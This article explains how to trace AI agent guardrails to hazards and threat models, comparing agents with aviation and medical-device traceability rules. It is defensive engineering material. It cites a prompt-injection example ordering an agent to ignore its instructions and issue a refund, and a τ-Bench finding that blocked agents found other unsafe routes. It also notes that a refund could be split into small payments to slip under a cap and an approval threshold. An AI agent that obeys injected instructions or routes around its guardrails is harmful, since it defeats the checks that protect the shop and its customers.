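# Tracing AI agent guardrails to hazards and threat models

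## What it means to trace a control to a hazard

In software and systems engineering, traceability means recording which requirement addresses which hazard, which part of the design meets that requirement, and which test checks it. Makers of aircraft and medical-device software keep these records because regulators expect them to. Makers of AI agents put filters, permission checks and approval steps around their products, but they are mostly not required to record what each one is for. To judge whether they should, we need to know what these records contain and which faults they can reveal.

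### Agents and their controls

An agent is an AI system, usually built on a large language model, that pursues a task by calling tools and acting on their results. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* describes three parts: a model that does the reasoning, tools (external functions such as a database query or a payment call), and written instructions. The model selects a tool, the software executes the call and returns the result, and this repeats until the model produces a final answer, an error occurs or the run reaches its maximum number of turns. A simple chatbot does not count as an agent because its model does not control a workflow. Tools let an agent's mistakes have effects beyond bad text, such as sending money to a stranger.

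A control is any measure meant to prevent or limit harm, whether in the design, the running software or a human procedure. Permission checks restrict which tools, files and accounts an agent may use; *AI Agent Security in 2026* (2026), a practitioner's blog post, gives the example of a summarising agent that tries to write to production systems. A sandbox is an isolated environment where the agent's code can run without affecting anything outside it. A classifier is a second trained model that labels the agent's inputs or outputs, for instance as a prompt injection, which is text that covertly gives the model instructions. An approval step stops the agent until a person agrees, and OpenAI recommends one for large refunds, payments and cancelled orders. System-prompt rules are sentences in the agent's standing instructions ("never refund more than 500 dollars"), and they work only when the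 model follows them.

Some of these controls are guardrails, meaning that they act while the agent runs by allowing, blocking, changing or escalating an action. Koch (2026) makes the same distinction in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* and treats assurance evidence as a separate category, which consists of the logs, approvals and audit reports that show which controls exist and whether they ran. A guardrail can be symbolic, which means it applies fixed program logic such as a comparison of two numbers, or neural, which means it relies on a trained model and so has some error rate.

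Developers usually stack several guardrails. The diagram in OpenAI's guide shows a customer message that orders the agent to ignore its instructions and refund $1,000. The message has to get past two model-based checks, a moderation service and a set of fixed rules before the agent can call the refund function. The guide advises developers to set up guardrails for risks they have already identified and to add more as new weaknesses appear. That presupposes a list of risks, and it would help to know which guardrail addresses which risk. For example, the guardrail in the guide's code sample trips when a customer seems likely to cancel a subscription. That is a sensible business alarm, but an engineer who inherited it in a live system without documentation could not tell whether anyone's safety depended on it.

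### Hazards and threats

The vocabulary for such a list comes from safety engineering. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a manual for one method of hazard analysis, starts from the loss, which is damage to anything that stakeholders value, such as a life, a vehicle, a reputation or a confidential file. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if conditions outside the system are bad enough. In the handbook's example of a nuclear plant, the hazard is a release of radioactive material, because the plant's engineers control it. Whether the release kills anyone depends on the wind and the distance to the nearest city, which they don't control.

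Two kinds of entry are easily mistaken for hazards under this definition. The first is a cause of a hazard, such as "brake failure", where the hazard is the vehicle coming too close to something. The second is a state the system must be in to do its job, such as "aircraft in flight", which can end in a loss but can't be prevented without making the aircraft useless. For an agent, "the model hallucinates" is like the first kind, and "the agent has access to the payment system" is like the second.

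A threat is a looser notion. Most of the definitions under *threat* in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, cover any circumstance or event that could harm an organisation through its information systems, with or without an attacker. A threat model is more specific. It documents who might attack a system, what they want, and which routes they might use. For example, a refund can go to the wrong account because of a customer's typing error or a thief's forged email. The hazard is the same in both cases, and checking that the money returns to the account that paid stops both. Other controls, such as an injection classifier, make sense only when someone has an attacker in mind. A record of what controls are for therefore has to accept both hazards and threats as starting points.

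### The chain and its two directions

A full trace links a loss to a hazard or threat, then to a safety requirement, a control, a test of that control, and the test's result. A safety requirement is a checkable statement of what the system must or must not do to prevent the hazard. Leveson and Thomas derive it by inverting the hazard, so "aircraft violate minimum separation" becomes "aircraft must satisfy minimum separation", and they put the number of the source item in brackets after each line. They also keep solutions out of the requirement. It should demand that violations be detected and collisions prevented, without prescribing a collision-avoidance system, since a better solution may exist. This also makes the trace more useful, because if a requirement merely describes the control ("there shall be an injection classifier"), the control meets it just by existing. *Towards Verifiably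 Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) follows the same steps for a calendar agent, from the value that users place on privacy to a requirement that notification emails contain only essential event details.

Each step in the chain is a trace link, which *Software and Systems Traceability for Safety-Critical Projects* (Cleland-Huang, Rayadurgam et al., 2015) defines as a specified association between a source item and a target item. A trace matrix is a table of all the links between two kinds of item. A hazard may have several controls, each of which may also address other hazards. For example, the control "log all LLM inputs and outputs" appears under at least three risks in the risk register of *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), a framework for governing agents. The register has columns for the risk, the control and the control's level but none for a test, so the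 chain stops at the control.

A control can be thoroughly documented and still not be linked to any hazard. Koch proposes writing each control as a tuple of seven fields: who acts, the kind of action, the resource it affects, the precondition, the decision (allow, deny, escalate and so on), the evidence it leaves behind, and the accountable owner. For a purchasing agent, the rule "only approved vendors may receive purchase orders" fits this format. The fields describe how the control operates and who answers for it, but not its aim. The aim belongs to an earlier step of the method, and a reader cannot recover it from the tuple unless someone includes it there.

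Engineers trace in both directions. Forward tracing starts from a hazard and identifies the controls that address it and the tests that would show those controls failing. Backward tracing starts from a control or a test and identifies why it is there. NASA's *SWE-052*, a rule in the agency's software engineering handbook, requires both. It says that forward tracing finds requirements that nobody has built or tested, while backward tracing finds code without a parent in the design and tests that check no requirement. NASA calls the parentless items orphans. It does not order their removal, but the project team has to discuss whether each one is necessary and, if it is, add the missing source. Westfall's *Bidirectional Requirements Traceability* gives two possible explanations for an orphan: either it is needed and someone forgot to write down the requirement, or it is "gold plating", an extra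 that nobody asked for and that testers may therefore never have examined.

Gotel and Finkelstein (1994), in *An analysis of the requirements traceability problem*, studied more than 100 practitioners and attributed most of their traceability problems to the links that come before a written requirement, which show where it came from and why. They attributed fewer to the links between requirement and code. The study is old and covers software in general, but for agents the links before the requirement are the ones that lead back to the hazard, and a list of guardrails omits them.

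A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Trace links can connect the parts of that argument. In a seminar report written with colleagues, Cleland-Huang suggested that tracing effort might do more good if it focused on connecting hazards, safety claims and the evidence for those claims.

### Defects as queries

Once the links are recorded as data, simple set queries can find several kinds of fault. *Trace Queries for Safety Requirements in High Assurance Systems* (Cleland-Huang, Heimdahl and colleagues, 2012) proposes reusable queries on this principle, to help show that safety requirements address the identified hazards and that the finished system meets those requirements.

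Let H be the set of documented hazards and threats, C the set of controls, and V the set of tests, counting only tests that a faulty control could fail. Let L be the set of links between hazards and controls, so that a pair (h, c) belongs to L when someone has recorded that control c answers hazard h. Let T be the set of links between controls and tests, made up of pairs (c, v). Then:

- Uncovered hazards = { h ∈ H : there is no c ∈ C with (h, c) ∈ L }
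- Orphaned controls = { c ∈ C : there is no h ∈ H with (h, c) ∈ L }
- Untested controls = { c ∈ C : there is no v ∈ V with (c, v) ∈ T }

The restriction on V excludes tests that confirm only that a classifier starts up and returns a label. Another useful query joins the two sets of links to find hazards with no tested control: { h ∈ H : there are no c and v with (h, c) ∈ L and (c, v) ∈ T }. This set contains every uncovered hazard and every hazard whose controls are all untested.

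A stale link, which was right when recorded but became wrong when one of its ends changed, is harder to catch. Zaytsev, summarising work by Mäder and Gotel, attributes stale links to items that change while nobody maintains the links between them. According to Cleland-Huang and colleagues (2015), tracing tools mark a link as "suspect" whenever either end changes. A program can find the suspect links, but somebody has to read both ends to decide whether a link is stale, because reformatting a control's code makes its links suspect even though they are still correct. OpenAI's guide contains a small example of a stale link. The text below its code sample explains a guardrail named for maths homework, but the sample defines the one about cancelled subscriptions. Presumably an editor replaced the code and overlooked the text.

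### A constructed example: the refund agent

The following case is constructed and describes no real company. An online shop runs an agent that reads customers' emails, looks up their orders and issues refunds of up to 500 dollars. Its developers have written down five hazards:

- H1: the agent pays a refund above the limit.
- H2: the agent pays a refund to the wrong account.
- H3: the agent shows one customer's data to another.
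- H4: the agent obeys instructions hidden in an email.
- H5: the agent pays the same refund twice.

H4 comes out of the threat model, since it takes an attacker to hide the instructions. The others can also happen by accident.

The agent has six controls. An amount cap (C1) rejects any payment call above 500 dollars. An account match (C2) compares the destination with the account that paid for the order. A personal-data filter (C3) scans outgoing messages for other customers' details. An injection classifier (C4) scans incoming emails. Human approval (C5) holds every refund above 200 dollars until an employee has seen it, which adds a second barrier against H1 in case the cap fails. A banned-word list (C6) blocks replies that contain certain words.

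Only the first three have tests. V1 is a request for 501 dollars, which should be refused. V2 is a request that names a stranger's account, and V3 is an attempt to obtain another customer's address.

| | C1 Amount cap | C2 Account match | C3 Personal-data filter | C4 Injection classifier | C5 Human approval | C6 Banned-word list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1 Refund above the limit | × | | | | × | |
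| H2 Refund to the wrong account | | × | | | | |
| H3 Data shown to another customer | | | × | | | |
| H4 Hidden instructions in an email | | | | × | | |
| H5 Same refund paid twice | | | | | | |
| Test | V1 | V2 | V3 | none | none | none |

The row for H5 is empty, so duplicate refunds are uncovered. None of the agent's six controls compares a request with the refunds already paid. The column for C6 has no cross, so the word list is an orphan. C4, C5 and C6 are untested. The joined query returns H4 and H5. H4, hidden instructions, does have a control, but nobody has checked whether it can distinguish a malicious email from an ordinary complaint.

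The findings need different remedies. H5 needs a requirement that the agent pay each approved refund at most once, and a control that meets it, such as checking the order number against past refunds. C4 and C5 need tests, and C5's test has to involve a person because it must show whether a busy employee reads the request before approving it. The word list, C6, calls for Westfall's choice. If the shop fears that the agent will insult a customer, that hazard is missing from the hazard list, and adding it gives C6 a parent. If nobody can name a reason for the word list, the developers can drop it, and any harmless replies it has been blocking will go through.

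Suppose the shop lowers its refund limit to 300 dollars and a manager updates the wording of H1. The cap is still 500 dollars, so V1 still requests 501 dollars and is refused. The crosses in the matrix don't change, even though the link between H1 and C1 is now stale.

### Whether links exist, whether they are right, and whether the control works

The queries check only whether links exist. A program can run them instantly and get the same answer every time, so this is the easiest property to check and the easiest to satisfy on paper. A developer who dislikes the empty row for H5 can put a cross under human approval, reasoning that an employee might notice a duplicate. The hazard then drops off the uncovered list, although the agent has not changed. Refunds below 200 dollars never reach the employee, and nothing in the example lets the employee see earlier refunds.

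Judging whether a link is correct takes someone who understands both the things it connects. Cleland-Huang and colleagues (2012) observed that the links software producers supply in practice are often incomplete or inaccurate. Agents add a further difficulty, because their requirements tend to start as ordinary prose that a person or a model has to turn into an enforceable rule. *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a systematic review by Dantas and Nowroozi (2026), reports that on one benchmark only 24.8 to 34.2 per cent of language models' translations from prose into a formal planning language kept their meaning. The benchmark tested planning problems, so the figure can't be used to estimate how many guardrail rules are wrong, but it does suggest that a second reader should check the link between a requirement and any rule a model derived from it.

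Tests and operating experience are needed to establish whether the linked control works, and the matrix can only point to that evidence. Koch notes that a log showing that a guardrail ran does not show that the system was safe. A control can also judge correctly but too late. OpenAI's development kit by default lets the agent continue while the guardrails check in parallel, so testing the injection classifier by itself would not reveal whether its verdict arrives before the agent sends the money.

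A control can do its job well and still leave the hazard in place. Dantas and Nowroozi cite a study on τ-Bench, a benchmark for agents that carry out transactions with tools, in which guards blocked 94 per cent of unsafe actions. In most settings the agents still completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Similarly, the refund agent cannot pay 600 dollars in one call, but it can make six payments of 100 dollars, each below both the cap and the approval threshold, and V1 would still pass.

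## What aviation and medical rules require

Civil aviation splits the work of tracing hazards to tests between two groups. Safety assessors work out how an aircraft's systems could fail and turn the results into requirements. Software developers then have to show that their code meets those requirements. Medical-device rules keep the hazard and the code in one record, which suits AI agents better because the people who build an agent often write its requirements themselves.

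### How failure severity sets the software level

The aviation standard for software is DO-178C, which the US standards body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE completed in 2011. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts it as one way to satisfy the airworthiness regulations. The FAA's advisory circular *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) allows manufacturers to propose another way, but those who choose DO-178C must follow it in all applicable respects.

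Safety assessors consider how each function of the aircraft could fail and rate the effects on the aircraft, the crew and the passengers. A failure that could kill people, usually with the loss of the aircraft, is catastrophic, and one that leads to a routine change of flight plan is minor. Each piece of software is assigned a level based on the worst failure it could cause or contribute to, from A for catastrophic to E for no effect on safety. The level determines how many objectives the developers must meet. Each objective is a result they have to demonstrate, for example that the source code traces back to requirements. They can choose how to meet each objective if the authority agrees.

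| Level | Worst failure | Objectives | Objectives needing an independent check | Trace links and code coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 | As B, plus modified condition/decision coverage and a check of machine code that matches no source line |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 | As C, plus decision coverage |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 | As D, plus links from high-level to low-level requirements, source code and further tests; statement coverage |
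| D | Minor | 26 | 2 | Links from system requirements to high-level requirements, and from those to tests |
| E | No safety effect | 0 | 0 | None |

Every later step depends on that rating. Holloway and Graydon (2018) describe the consequences of a wrong rating in *Explicate ’78*, a NASA project that wrote out the safety argument implied by DO-178C. If software that can destroy the aircraft is rated D, its developers are more likely to introduce critical errors and miss them. If a minor function is rated A, its developers spend money unnecessarily.

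### From system requirement to test

In a constructed example, the assessors require an airliner to warn its crew when it descends close to the ground with the landing gear up. The software developers refine this into a high-level requirement, which describes what the software does as seen from outside. The software must sound the warning within one second when the altimeter reads below 500 feet and any of the three gear legs is not locked down. A low-level requirement is detailed enough for a programmer to write code from it without asking anyone. Here it might state that a function reads the altitude every 50 milliseconds, averages the last four readings and compares the average with 500. The code implements these requirements, and tests check it at 499 feet with one leg unlocked and with abnormal inputs, such as an altimeter that has stopped responding.

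At Level D, developers only have to link the system requirement to the high-level requirement, and the high-level requirement to its tests, so the inside of the software can stay a black box. From Level C upwards, they also have to link the high-level requirement to the low-level one, and the low-level one to the code and to its own tests. Levels B and A mostly add more thorough coverage of the code and more checks by people who did not write it, with hardly any new links.

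Holloway and Graydon tried to find out why DO-178C's objectives are supposed to be enough. At Level D, the standard requires high-level requirements to comply with the system requirements, be accurate and consistent, and be traceable. Although DO-178C requires every line of code to trace to a requirement, many of the objectives themselves have no recorded reason. Neither the standard nor its supporting document explains, for example, why these three objectives suffice at Level D or why Level C needs three more. Members of the committee that revised the standard broadly agreed that nearly all the objectives were necessary but disagreed, sometimes intensely, about why.

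### Requirements without a parent

DO-178C uses the confusing name "derived requirements" for requirements that come out of the design work rather than from a higher-level requirement. The term also covers requirements that add behaviour beyond what the higher-level requirement specifies. In the landing-gear example, a developer might decide that when one altimeter fails, the software should switch to the other and suppress warnings for two seconds while the readings settle. This behaviour isn't in any higher-level requirement, and the crew gets no warnings for those two seconds.

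The standard allows such requirements, but even at Level D the developers have to justify each one and send it to the system safety assessors, who judge whether it affects a hazard. Holloway and Graydon regard this step as essential to the standard's argument for safety. DO-178C uses evidence that software is correct to conclude that it is safe. That inference doesn't hold in general, because software can correctly implement a dangerous requirement. It holds only if the safety assessors have seen every requirement, including those the developers added.

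The aviation rule could help with the refund agent. Suppose an engineer adds code to repeat a payment call when the payment service does not answer within ten seconds. This is sensible, but if the service was only slow, the customer gets the refund twice. A query for items without a parent might find the retry rule months later. The aviation rule would require the engineer, when writing the retry rule, to report it to someone whose job is to look for hazards.

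### Code that no requirement explains

Developers can complete all these links and still ship code that no requirement calls for. To catch such code, DO-178C requires structural coverage analysis, in which developers run their requirements-based tests, record which parts of the code execute, and account for any that do not.

The required test coverage depends on the level. For example, one line of the refund agent's code pays if the amount is at most 500 dollars and the account matches. Statement coverage, which starts at Level C, needs only one test that makes the payment statement run, such as a request for 400 dollars to the right account. Decision coverage, which starts at Level B, also needs a test that makes the whole condition false, such as a request for 501 dollars. Neither test shows whether the account check has any effect. Modified condition/decision coverage, required at Level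 A, needs tests showing that each part of the condition can change the outcome by itself, so the developer has to add a request for 400 dollars to a stranger's account. For a condition with *n* independent parts, this takes at least *n* + 1 tests, whereas testing every combination would take 2ⁿ.

Code that did not run may have any of these explanations:

- The tests missed a case that the requirements cover. The developers add a test.
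- A requirement is missing or incomplete. They write it and test it.
- The code is extraneous, meaning that it traces to no requirement. They normally remove it. Dead code, which is there because of a design error, is one kind.
- The code is deactivated, meaning that someone included it on purpose but this configuration does not use it, such as an option for another airline. They may keep it, but they need evidence that it cannot run by accident.

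The FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014) tells the agency's engineers to check that developers have categorized such leftover code correctly. Developers have an obvious reason to label extraneous code "deactivated", since deactivated code can stay and extraneous code usually has to be removed. DO-178C also explicitly requires any test used to establish coverage to trace to a requirement. Otherwise a developer could write a test just to make an unexplained line run, which would remove it from the list of code that no test has run.

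This analysis would find the refund agent's banned-word list. The scan runs on every reply, but no test contains a banned word, so the statement that blocks a reply never runs, and somebody has to explain why it exists. The analysis would not find the missing check for duplicate refunds, because that check has no code to leave unexecuted, so finding it requires a search that starts from hazards.

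### The medical chain

IEC 62304, the international standard for medical-device software, requires manufacturers to link each hazardous situation that software could contribute to with the software item involved, that item with the specific software cause, the cause with the risk control measure, and the measure with its verification. The vocabulary comes from ISO 14971, the general standard on risk management for medical devices, which defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, such as a drug that stops a patient's breathing at high doses, and a hazardous situation as one in which somebody is exposed to a hazard. Leveson and Thomas define hazards as states of the system, so their hazards correspond more closely to ISO's hazardous situations.

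A hypothetical infusion pump illustrates the chain. The hazardous situation is a patient connected to a pump running at ten times the prescribed rate. The software item is the module that reads the keypad, and the cause is that it drops the decimal point when a nurse types quickly, so 2.5 becomes 25. The risk control measure is a separate module that refuses any rate above the maximum for the drug. To verify it, a tester enters 25 and checks whether the pump refuses.

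ISO 14971 requires manufacturers to verify both that each risk control is present in the device and that it reduces the risk. They must also look for new risks that the control creates. For example, a pump that blocks high rates will block them even in the rare case when a doctor wants one.

The standard also ranks controls. A manufacturer should first try to design the hazard out, then add protective measures, and rely on warnings and training only after that. For an agent, removing the payment tool would rank first, capping payments second, and an instruction in the system prompt last, because it amounts to a warning.

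As in aviation, the amount of work depends on the possible harm. Under IEC 62304, class C software could contribute to death or serious injury, and class B software to lesser injury. Class A software poses no unacceptable risk once controls outside the software are taken into account. The hazard chain applies to classes B and C. When assigning a class, the manufacturer assumes that the probability of software failure is 1, because engineers have no agreed method for estimating how often a software fault will cause a failure. After each change, the manufacturer must analyse whether the change has introduced new causes of a hazardous situation or interfered with an existing control, which, on paper, directly addresses the problem of stale links.

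### What the FDA wants to see

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recognises both standards, and its own guidance describes what manufacturers should submit before they sell a device. Its 2005 software guidance called for a separate traceability analysis that linked hazards to the implementation and testing of their mitigations. The 2023 version, which replaced it, spreads this material across the risk management file, the requirements and the test documents. It sets two documentation levels, basic and enhanced. A device needs the enhanced level if a software failure could present a hazardous situation with a probable risk of death or serious injury. That risk is judged before any risk controls, so a manufacturer can't cite the quality of its safeguards as a reason to submit less evidence about them.

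The FDA's cybersecurity guidance, finalized in 2023 and revised since, starts the chain from a threat model. The manufacturer documents how attackers could reach the device and the systems around it, assesses the risks, chooses controls and tests them. A security risk management report must then include trace links between the threat model, the risk assessment, the list of software components and the tests. For the infusion pump, the threat might be an intruder on the hospital network who sends a false rate command. The control would be to accept only signed commands, and the test would be to send an unsigned one. The guidance calls for both this sort of test, meant to show that a control defeats a particular threat, and open-ended penetration testing.

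FDA guidance also has manufacturers rate security risks on a different scale, based on how easily someone could exploit a weakness, because past frequency does little to predict what an attacker will try next. The guidance is not binding, but since March 2023 a federal statute has required makers of devices that can connect to the internet to submit plans for handling vulnerabilities and a list of software components.

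### Two reasons to trace

These links can show that the developers followed a sound process, in which every requirement led to code and tests and nobody added anything the requirements didn't call for. They can also show that somebody dealt with each hazard.

DO-178C's trace links mainly support confidence in the evidence. Holloway and Graydon reconstructed the standard's argument and separated claims about the software itself from claims about how much confidence the evidence deserves. They put the low-level requirements and their links with the confidence claims. None of the links inside DO-178C begins at a hazard, because the hazards belong to the separate safety assessment. The medical chain begins at a hazardous situation and mainly supports claims about the device itself.

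An agent developer who copied only the aviation half could show that the requirements were implemented correctly, but not that they were the right requirements. Holloway and Graydon similarly warn that DO-178C by itself would not serve software communities well if their developers create their own requirements. They also doubt that aviation can keep the two processes apart indefinitely, as software takes over more functions and becomes harder to separate from the system around it.

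### The missing proof that the standards work

Regulators adopted these standards without much measurement of what they achieve. In a NASA memorandum on a May 2014 workshop, Graydon and Holloway (2015) treat reliance on such standards as an unplanned experiment, in which developers build the software, certifiers approve it because it conforms, and everyone finds out afterwards whether it was safe. In *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, a shorter paper from the same workshop, Graydon and Holloway find little compelling evidence that the standards are effective overall, and they note that definitive evidence is rare even for the individual techniques the standards recommend. Critics also complain that the standards cost too much and emphasize process over what the software does. Critics of the Common Criteria, a comparable standard for IT security, say it had little visible effect on the number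 of known vulnerabilities.

Graydon and Holloway don't accept defenders' argument that aviation's excellent safety record shows these standards work. The same careful engineers might produce both the conformance and the safety, in which case the standard would have contributed little. Nobody has measured the correlation between conformance and safety, which would be hard to do because accidents are rare, standards go through several versions, and some assessors are reportedly more lenient than others. Even if a standard worked for the simpler aircraft of the past, it might fail for more autonomous ones.

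Another defence is that things clearly go wrong without a given rule. Without version control, for instance, the software that was tested may not be the software that flies. Similarly, a developer who has no trace links between hazards and tests cannot tell whether anyone has tested the safeguard against a particular hazard. These are good arguments for both practices, but they show only that the practices are necessary. A standard can include every practice known to be necessary and still miss one that nobody has thought of.

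Some critics object that DO-178C addresses correctness and ignores safety. Holloway and Graydon reply that these critics have overlooked the separate safety assessment. If the requirements contain everything necessary for safety, correct software is safe. This is a fair defense of aviation's approach, but it makes safety depend on the requirements, and Graydon and Holloway cite some evidence that defects in requirements are a bigger problem than defects in implementation.

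The workshop's participants also discussed what it would mean for a standard to "work". It might reduce uncertainty about the software, prevent particular known mistakes, teach developers good habits, keep out incompetent developers, or give certifiers leverage. That leverage could be important in practice, because an assessor who can refuse a certificate can insist on a safer design even if the standard is badly worded. Most agents have no such assessor, so a trace record for an agent has to be useful to the people who keep it. The evidence does not settle whether aviation's standards owe much of their success to certifiers' leverage. If they do, agent developers would be copying the paperwork without the part that made it effective.

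### Where the comparison with agents breaks down

A language model consists of billions of numerical weights, and no particular group of them implements a rule such as "never refund more than 500 dollars". Structural coverage is therefore meaningless for these models. In a dense model, nearly every weight helps produce every word, so a single prompt would achieve something like full statement coverage while testing almost nothing. Researchers have proposed counting the artificial neurons that a set of tests activates, but individual neurons don't correspond to requirements, so testers can't use the count to find behaviour that no requirement calls for.

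The idea of extraneous code is even harder to apply to an AI agent. DO-178C expects testing to give confidence that software has no unintended functions. By aviation's definition, nearly everything the model inside the refund agent can do is extraneous. It can write poems, translate Portuguese and explain how to pick a lock. These abilities trace to none of the shop's requirements, and the shop's engineers cannot delete them as they would delete an unused function.

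Any safety case holds only for a stated use, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) keeps that condition for the most capable AI systems. *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) explains how engineers normally define the context a safety case covers. They draw a boundary around the parts of the world that count as the system, usually the parts the designer controls. They then specify an operational design domain, the set of conditions under which they will argue that the system is safe. If they draw the boundary too narrowly, nobody deals with some of the risks, and if they draw it too widely, they become answerable for things they cannot influence.

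Long argues that it is unclear how to apply these methods to advanced AI, or whether they work there, because anyone who tries soon runs into unsolved scientific problems. He thinks these problems belong to agent foundations, the theoretical study of what agents are and how they reason. An agent with a web browser and a command line illustrates the difficulty. Its designer does not control the websites it reads or, in many cases, the model it runs on, so the boundary could reasonably be drawn in several places. Its operating domain is also hard to define, because the product's appeal is that users can ask for anything. The refund agent is an easier case because it has one job and few tools, although customers can still write anything in an email.

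Hazards may also be unknown in advance, for aircraft as well as agents. Holloway and Graydon illustrate the idea of an assumption with an argument that engineers have eliminated all identified hazards, which relies on their having identified all the credible ones. Aircraft designers can draw on decades of accident reports on similar machines, whereas agent designers have only a few years of incidents, and a new model may be able to do things that its predecessor could not. A complete trace matrix for an agent is therefore weaker evidence than a complete one for an altimeter.

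Some AI safety researchers would go further and drop safety engineering as the main model for the field. They say it is meant for managing the complexity of machines that people designed, whereas an AI model is a fairly simple structure whose learned contents are poorly understood and which might work against its overseers. Long also notes that safety assurance usually focuses on harm from intended use and sets aside adversarial use. The FDA's cybersecurity guidance shows that a trace can start from an outside attacker, but it has no equivalent for a component that might itself be the adversary.

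Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, objects to the claim at the top of the chain. He criticises a proposal that would require a company to halt development if outside auditors found its safety argument unconvincing. He thinks nobody currently knows, even in theory, how to argue convincingly that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe, and he expects such arguments to become a stamp of approval for companies that carry on regardless. A trace matrix supports a smaller claim and can be accurate while the agent is unsafe, but a company could still present it as more than that.

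### What the links can still cover

These objections apply mostly to the model. The tools, permissions and checks around it are ordinary software, which an engineer can trace like any other code. University of York researchers are interested in that layer. The university's *New white paper* (2024), which announces a study of AI guardrails, suggests that the usual idea of a guardrail may be too simple and looks to safety engineering for more specific and detailed risk controls for general-purpose AI.

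The medical device software standard IEC 62304 already covers components that nobody can inspect, which it calls software of unknown provenance (SOUP). SOUP is software that the manufacturer did not develop for the device, such as a purchased operating system, or for which it lacks adequate development records. The manufacturer has to state what it needs the component to do, review the supplier's published list of faults where that is relevant to safety, and consider unexpected results from the component as a possible cause of a hazardous situation. It does not have to trace requirements into the component's code. A language model fits the definition quite well, but its supplier has no complete list of faults to publish.

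The duplicate refund fits this chain. The hazardous situation is that the shop is about to pay for an order it has already refunded. The software item is the model, and the cause is that it reads a customer's second email as a new claim. A control outside the model checks the order number against the refunds already paid. To verify the control, a tester makes the payment call twice and confirms that the second call fails. Whoever writes the trace doesn't need to know why the model misread the email. They assume that at some point it will, much as manufacturers following IEC 62304 assume that software will fail.

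This works because a refund has to pass through one narrow function with an amount, an account and an order number. It works less well when the harm is in the text. Comparing two fields can't determine whether a reply indirectly reveals another customer's address, so the personal-data filter has to interpret the text, and its link ends in an error rate measured on a sample of messages. It works worst for general tools. Permission to run shell commands is one item in the matrix but covers deleting files, sending data to strangers and installing other software. A cross in that row is fairly uninformative unless the developer splits the permission into narrower ones, and a narrower agent is less useful. The comparison with certified software is therefore strongest for agents with few, specific tools.

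### How aviation treats learned components

Aviation authorities face a similar problem because manufacturers want to use neural networks for tasks such as recognising a runway from a camera image. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set out an approach called learning assurance in a concept paper, whose second issue appeared in 2024. Developers first define the learned component's operating domain, such as the range of light, weather and approach angles. They then write requirements for data that covers this domain, collect data sets and check them against the requirements. They train the model, test it on data it has not seen, and test it again once it is installed on the aircraft's hardware. Developers trace the function to the data, and the data to the trained model and its tests, but they do not trace it to the model's weights.

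In November 2025 EASA opened a consultation on a first set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. Since 2019 a joint committee of EUROCAE and the US engineering society SAE has been working on ED-324, also called ARP6983, a process standard for learned components.

Engineers can also leave the learned component unexplained and limit what it can do. In run-time assurance, described in ASTM standard F3269, a simple, trusted monitor watches a complex function and switches to a plain backup when the function is about to leave its safe limits. The monitor acts as a guardrail. Under DO-178C, it must meet the software level set by the worst failure it guards against, even where the function it watches can take a lower level. For an agent, this would mean testing the check on payments as strictly as the largest possible loss demands, however capable the model is.

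These approaches cover systems much narrower than a general-purpose agent. EASA's concept paper covers systems that assist people or work alongside them, and models that stop learning before approval. The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service, from "learning" AI, which continues to change, and recommends starting with applications where a failure does little harm. Many agents call a model that another company hosts and can replace. By aviation's standards, if a supplier replaced the model behind a shop's refund agent, the agent would be a new and unapproved system, and the shop would have to show which of its earlier test results still applied before the agent issued more refunds.

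## Experiments and defect records from software projects

Trace links can be tested in controlled experiments, unlike a whole aviation software standard such as DO-178C, because an experimenter can give them to programmers for some tasks and withhold them for others. Most of this research concerns ordinary software, where links run from requirements to code or tests rather than from hazards to controls. *The Impact of Traceability on Software Maintenance and Evolution* (2021), a review of 63 studies from 2000 to 2020, concludes that the field still needs strong evidence from industry.

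### Maintenance tasks with and without links

Mäder and Egyed (2012), in *Assessing the effect of requirements traceability for software maintenance*, gave real maintenance tasks on two existing software projects to 52 people, who had trace links for only half of the tasks. With links they worked 21 per cent faster on average and produced 60 per cent more correct solutions. Mäder and Egyed extended the experiment to 71 people in *Do developers benefit from requirements traceability* (2015). These participants were 24 per cent faster with links and produced 50 per cent more correct solutions.

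According to a summary by itemis, a company that sells traceability software, the larger experiment had four tasks on GanttProject, a work-scheduling program, and four on iTrust, a web application for medical records. For the GanttProject tasks, the experimenters used unchanged bug reports from the project's issue tracker. For iTrust, they compared older descriptions of what the software should do with current ones and turned the differences into change requests. The 71 participants completed 461 tasks, an average of about 6.5 each.

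Everyone used the same tool. When links were available, a separate window listed them by the names of the items they connected, and clicking one opened the source file and highlighted the relevant code. Mäder and Egyed report in *Do Software Engineers Benefit from Source Code Navigation with Traceability* that links changed how people moved through the code and helped them immediately, without training.

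The participants in the larger experiment sketched their solutions on paper, so that the results would depend more on their ability to solve the problem and less on their programming skill. The experimenters scored each solution as incorrect, partly correct or fully correct. They accepted any solution that removed the bug or produced the desired change, even if the project's developers had done it differently.

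A task took 889 seconds on average without links and 678 seconds with them. The share of correct solutions rose from 50 to 74 per cent, so the "50 per cent more" is a relative figure. In absolute terms, the links led to a right solution instead of a wrong one in roughly one task out of four. That matters more than the three and a half minutes saved, at least if a wrong fix reaches customers.

In the 2012 paper, Mäder and Egyed made a first estimate of whether the links are worth creating by comparing the time saved with the initial effort of setting them up. If creating the links takes *S* seconds and they save 211 seconds on each later task, the team recovers its time after *S*/211 tasks. A team that spent 40 hours on links would need about 680 tasks. This calculation leaves out the wrong solutions that the links prevent, which would reduce the number of tasks needed, and the work of keeping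 the links current, which would increase it.

### What the participants did not have to do

These are large effects for such a simple aid, but the participants were given the links and didn't have to create them, argue about them or update them after a change. They were also working on other people's software. An engineer who wrote the payment code last month already knows where the refund limit is, so she would probably gain less than a newcomer.

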